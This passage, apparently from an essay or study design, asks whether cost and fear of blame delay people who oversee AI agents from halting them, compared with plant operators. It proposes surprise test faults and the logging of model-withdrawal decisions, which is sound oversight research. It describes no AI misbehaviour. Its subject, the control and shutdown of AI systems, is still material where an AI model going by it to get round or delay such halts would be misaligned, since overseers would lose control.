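- If the unjustified delay was practically the same in all four groups, neither cost nor blame would be causing it, and step 3 would fail in this setting.
- If people in group D stopped at the best moment or earlier, step 3 would fail there even if the groups differed.
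- If cost lengthened the delay and the manager's review did not, Herrmann would be right about restarts, but the part of the analogy about blame would be wrong. Companies should then spend their effort on cheaper pauses.
- If nearly all the late stops came from people who had not recognised the danger, better displays and automatic suspension would matter more than anyone's willingness to act.

These results would show whether cost and blame delay people who oversee agents, but not whether those people react as plant operators do. To compare the two groups, researchers would have to run the same four conditions with experienced operators on a plant simulator. If blame delayed the operators but not the people overseeing agents, the analogy would be wrong even though step 1 was right.

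If the study found no effect, people might still hesitate over large stops, because an awkward conversation with a manager is much milder than the blame for halting a real business. Companies could learn more by inserting harmless test faults into their real agent systems without warning the staff on duty. They could promise some randomly chosen teams that nobody would review a needless halt, then compare how quickly those teams and the others acted.

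Nobody can run such a trial on the withdrawal of flagship models, because withdrawals are too rare and too expensive. Developers could instead record when the first evidence of danger appeared, who saw it, and when somebody made the decision. They would need to do this both when they withdrew a model and when they considered withdrawing one but kept it running.
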